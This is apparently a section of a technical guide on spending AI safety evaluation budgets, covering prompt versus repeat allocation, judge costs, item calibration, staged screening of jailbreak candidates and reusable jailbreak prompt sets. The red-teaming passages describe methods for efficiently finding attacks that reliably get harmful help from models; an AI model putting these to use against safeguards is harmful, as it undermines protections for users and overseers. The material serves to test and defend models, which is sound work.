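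Judging responses can cost more than generating them. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, one agent's attempts at 20 papers cost about $8,000. According to figures in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, grading those attempts costs $1,320 with a small judge model and about $16,600 with a larger one. Checking an automated judge can also take human labour. Timm and colleagues had five members of their red team label 600 responses by hand to measure their judge's error rate.

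Good prompts take work too, even when a language model writes the first draft. To get 180 technical requests, Timm and colleagues had a model draft 450, refined them over several rounds, and had two outside experts rate each request they kept.

For agents, the tester also has to decide how much compute each attempt can use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results in March 2026 suggesting that tests with modest compute limits underestimate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. A low limit allows more attempts within the same budget, but it can make a dangerous agent look harmless.

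### More prompts or more responses to each?

Suppose a tester wants to estimate a failure rate and can afford $T$ responses, with $m$ responses to each of $n$ prompts. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}=\frac{m\,\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{T}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between responses to the same prompt. This is Miller's formula from earlier, with the total number of responses held fixed. Raising $m$ increases the variance unless every prompt has the same failure rate, so the best choice is one response per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different kind of estimate, on the assumption that new independent prompts are free.

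For a model that fails 10% of the time, the two variances add up to 0.09. Suppose $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.04, $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.05, and the budget is 1,000 responses. Running 1,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.0095, while running 200 prompts five times each gives 0.0158. Running 360 prompts once each would also give 0.0158, with about a third as many responses. The extra prompts have to be different requests, because the design effect means that near-duplicates waste responses in much the same way as repeats.

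New prompts are rarely free, though. If a prompt costs $c_p$ to write and check, and a response costs $c_r$ to generate and judge, the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

responses to each prompt. With the variances above, a prompt that costs 20 times as much as a response should get five responses. Expert-reviewed prompts for a cheap chat model could easily reach that ratio. If a prompt costs no more than a response, as may happen with agents, the formula gives 1.1, so one attempt per task is about right.

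Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways of dividing the same number of calls among up to 200 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. One plan added new questions first, then varied the wording of the instructions once all 200 were in use. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. At larger budgets, the plan's error was half that of asking every question once with a single wording.

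### When to repeat a prompt

Repetition is the right choice when a tester has already run every prompt on a fixed list and wants a more precise score for that list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the correction for a list of $N$ prompts, which replaces the term for differences between prompts with

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}$$

This reaches zero when $n=N$, leaving only the variation between responses. With the same variances, running a 200-prompt benchmark five times instead of once cuts the standard error of the score on those prompts from 1.6 to 0.7 percentage points. It reduces the standard error much less when the score is used to estimate how the model handles similar prompts that are not on the list.

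Testers also need to repeat prompts when they care about particular ones and failures on each are rare. If a model gives dangerous help with one request 1% of the time, a single response will almost certainly look safe. It takes 69 responses to have an even chance of seeing a failure and 299 to have a 95% chance, so a budget of 1,000 responses can test only three such prompts to the 95% level. A tester who wants to find any failure, and has 1,000 equally promising prompts, should still run each of them once. Some will probably fail far more often than others, and running them all makes the tester more likely to include one of those.

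*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing which prompt to repeat next. One aim is to count the prompts on which a model behaves well at least 95% of the time. The method keeps a probability distribution for each prompt's pass rate and updates it after every response. It then picks the prompt whose next response should most reduce uncertainty in the count.

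For example, suppose all pass rates are equally likely at the start. After two passes and three failures, the chance that the true pass rate is above 95% is less than one in 10,000, so further responses to that prompt would be wasted. After five passes and no failures, the chance is only 26%. It takes 58 passes in a row to raise that chance to 95%, so prompts that seem safe use up most of the budget.

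On two small agent tests, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than sampling every prompt equally. It offered little advantage on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, because GPT-4o mini responded to nearly all of them the same way. Refusal tests often produce such uniform results, so a safety tester shouldn't expect the larger reduction.

Jo and Wilson suggest a simpler procedure called *Neyman allocation*. The tester runs every question a few times as a pilot, then divides the remaining budget $B$ in proportion to how much the results on each question varied:

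$$m_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\,B$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the results on question $i$. A prompt that fails half the time gets about five times as many responses as one that fails 1% of the time. This makes the average more precise, but it is dangerous when failures are rare. A prompt with no failures in the pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no further responses, although a prompt that fails 5% of the time will usually pass a short pilot. Guaranteeing every prompt some responses after the pilot would avoid this.

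### Paying for more judges

A tester can judge existing responses again instead of collecting more. Messing studied this using 141 responses from four models to 36 prompts in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three language models judged the responses, using several versions of the instructions.

The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average safety score. Judges' disagreements over particular responses added 17%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected their scores added 12%. Random variation between repeated calls to the same judge with the same question contributed less than 0.5%.

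Using three judges with three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judgement per response. A design with 120 times the cost, mostly because it repeated every judgement eight times, cut the error by only another 5%. With no increase in budget, scoring fewer responses with a wider range of judges reduced the error by 9%.

The sample is small, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so the exact shares may not hold for other tests. But the main result fits the earlier evidence that changing the judge can affect a failure rate more than changing the prompts. This result is most useful for testing agents, whose responses are expensive. At PaperBench's prices, adding two small judges would raise the cost per paper from $466 to $598, or 28%, while adding two attempts would triple it.

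Averaging over judges doesn't correct a mistake they all make. Only human labels can reveal such a mistake, so part of the judging budget should go to having people check a random sample of responses.

### When calibration pays for itself

For ranking, calibration usually takes the most upfront work. Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated AIR-Bench's 5,694 items on 72 models. Collecting those results from scratch would take about 410,000 responses. Their six-item adaptive test then saves 5,688 responses for each new model, so the savings would equal the responses used for calibration after about 72 new models.

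The general formula for the number of new models is

$$S=\frac{MN}{r-k}$$

where $M$ is the number of calibration models, $N$ is the number of items, $k$ is the length of the short test, and $r$ is the number of prompts each new model would otherwise get. When the alternative is the full benchmark, $r$ equals $N$ and the answer is close to $M$. A tester has to evaluate about as many new models as went into the calibration.

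Few testers would have to choose between six adaptive prompts and all 5,694, because a random subset of 38 AIR-Bench prompts already ranks models well and needs no calibration. Compared with that subset, the adaptive test saves only 32 responses per model and breaks even after about 12,800 models. On Anthropic Red Team, random selection needs more than 51 prompts but fewer than 260 to match 51 adaptive ones, so calibration breaks even only after more than 320 models. On HarmBench, random selection did just as well at the sizes tested, so calibration would not be worthwhile for any number of models. Item estimates also go out of date, so a tester may have to recalibrate long before breaking even.

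Spagliardi and colleagues recommend item response theory for benchmarks that are expensive to run and will be used repeatedly, and advise against it for one-off tests. The break-even figures suggest a stricter rule for chat models, calibrating only when someone has already published the responses. Four of the six benchmarks Spagliardi and colleagues used met that condition because the results were on public leaderboards.

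That makes shared data valuable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public repository of results on individual items, and the EvalEval Coalition, a research group, runs a project that converts results from different testing programs into one format. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. For agents, this looks exaggerated, because using every result twice would halve the cost at best, while keeping only tasks of medium difficulty already makes agent tests 2 to 3.5 times cheaper. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks that require training a model from scratch, for which no general shortening method exists.

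### Predicting difficulty from the text

Another way to save on calibration is to estimate an item's properties from its wording. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used results from 172 models on 22 datasets, including AIR-Bench. They converted each question into an embedding and trained a second model to predict difficulty from it, fitting the predictions to explain the existing responses. A tester can then estimate a new question's difficulty without running it on any model. Truong and colleagues found that this worked about as well as ordinary calibration at a much lower cost.

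They used the one-parameter model, so they predicted difficulty but not discrimination. Their method can help an adaptive test match prompts to a model's ability, but it can't identify the few highly discriminating items that made a six-item AIR-Bench test possible. The difficulty of safety prompts may also be harder to predict than that of exam questions, because a prediction based mainly on what a prompt asks for would miss the large effect that rewording had on AdvBench.

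Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, do without past responses altogether. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science it requires. The program groups questions with similar ratings and keeps a representative of each group. To test $m$ models with $k$ questions each, the total number of calls is

$$km+\ell N$$

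where $N$ is the size of the benchmark and $\ell$ is the number of preparatory calls per question. Here $\ell$ is 16, or 1 with a small network trained to imitate the ratings. The tinyBenchmarks method, by comparison, relied on the results of 319 earlier models. Using 0.5% of the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Bean and colleagues predicted full scores with an average error of 2.9 percentage points.

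By the same reasoning, a method with 16 calls per question breaks even against the full benchmark after about 16 new models. But the scales describe the abilities a question requires, not whether a model would refuse it. A safety version would need different scales, perhaps for how openly a prompt states its harmful purpose and whether it hides the request in a story. It would also have to beat a random subset, which takes no model calls to choose and which Ling and colleagues showed is hard to improve on.

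### Cheap screens before full tests

A tester looking for attacks that work reliably can try many candidates briefly and test only the promising ones in full. Timm and colleagues did this on four models with 1,500 candidates, each a way of presenting a harmful request. Their full set held 360 requests in five domains.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Total requests | Success rate needed in a domain |
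|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 40 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | up to 120 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | up to 360 | 75% |

The cutoffs applied separately to each combination of candidate, model and domain. The first stage took 240,000 runs, compared with 2.16 million for testing every candidate on every request. Later stages added runs only for combinations that passed.

The screen loses few good candidates because its first cutoff is lenient. If trials are independent, a candidate with a true success rate of 75% gets at least four successes out of eight about 97% of the time. One with a true rate of 25% does so 11% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% only 0.5% of the time. A first cutoff of six out of eight, as strict as the last one, would have rejected about a third of the candidates with a true rate of 75%.

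Real trials aren't fully independent. Half of the requests in each stage were highly technical and half were plainer. A candidate that always worked on the plainer requests and never on the technical ones would pass both screens every time, then fail the third stage with a 50% success rate. This wastes runs but doesn't produce a false result.

The automated judge's mistakes matter more. In the hand-labelled sample, it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those rates applied to every candidate, one with a true success rate of 75% would appear to succeed only 58% of the time. It would pass the first cutoff 79% of the time instead of 97%, and would almost certainly fail the last one. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more working attacks than they found. Some of the money saved by screening would be well spent on having people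 check candidates that narrowly failed.

Screening by success rate is a poor way to find new kinds of failure. A candidate that works on one request in ten rarely passes the first stage, even if it exploits a weakness that nobody has seen before. A red team looking for new failures should read the successful attempts of rejected candidates before discarding them.

Testing in stages can also save money when ranking models. Flash-HELM, a cheaper version of Stanford's general-purpose HELM tests, tests every model roughly and then tests only the leaders more thoroughly. Truong and colleagues object that low-ranked models matter too, especially for safety. A safety tester could instead use the extra runs on models whose failure rates are close to the level that would block their release.

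### Reusing a set of attacks

Timm and colleagues screen the candidates again for each model they test, whereas Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, search for prompts only once. They used existing methods to generate attacks for 200 HarmBench requests, tried the attacks on four small open models, and selected a fixed set of prompts to run on other models. The table compares three ways of choosing the set, using ten models not used in the selection. Two models count as separated if the 95% intervals for their attack success rates don't overlap.

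| How they chose the prompts | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models separated | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Most successful on the four models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| Most successful for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% |

Choosing the prompts with the highest overall success raised the success rate by 29 percentage points, but those prompts succeeded on no more of the requests than a random set did. They were also worse at telling models apart, because a prompt that works on nearly every model can't separate them. Taking the requests in turn had a somewhat lower success rate but covered many more requests, which makes it the best of the three methods for finding failures. For ranking models, random selection was slightly better and didn't require trying the prompts on any model first. None of the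 success rates estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use, since all the prompts are attacks.

A reusable prompt set reduces the work of testing each new model, but it can miss a weakness that only the new model has. Developers can also train on a fixed set. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues propose rerunning the selection with newer models and attacks, so a tester should budget for replacing the set regularly.

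### A spending rule for each purpose

| Purpose | Spend the budget on | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a few models once | One response to each prompt in a random subset, then more prompts for models that are too close to call | Calibrating the items |
| Ranking many models over time | A short test calibrated on responses that already exist | Paying for calibration when a slightly longer random subset would do |
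| Estimating a failure rate | One response to each of as many distinct requests as possible, several judges, and human labels for a sample | Paraphrases and repeated responses, unless new prompts are expensive |
| Scoring a model on a fixed benchmark | Every prompt once, then repeats | Treating the result as precise for other prompts |
| Checking a few very dangerous requests | Hundreds of responses to each | Stopping after a handful of safe responses |
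| Finding attacks that work reliably | A small, lenient screen, then a full test of the survivors | A first cutoff as strict as the final one |
| Finding new kinds of failure | Many different attacks with a few tries each, and people to read the successes | Choosing attacks by success rate alone |
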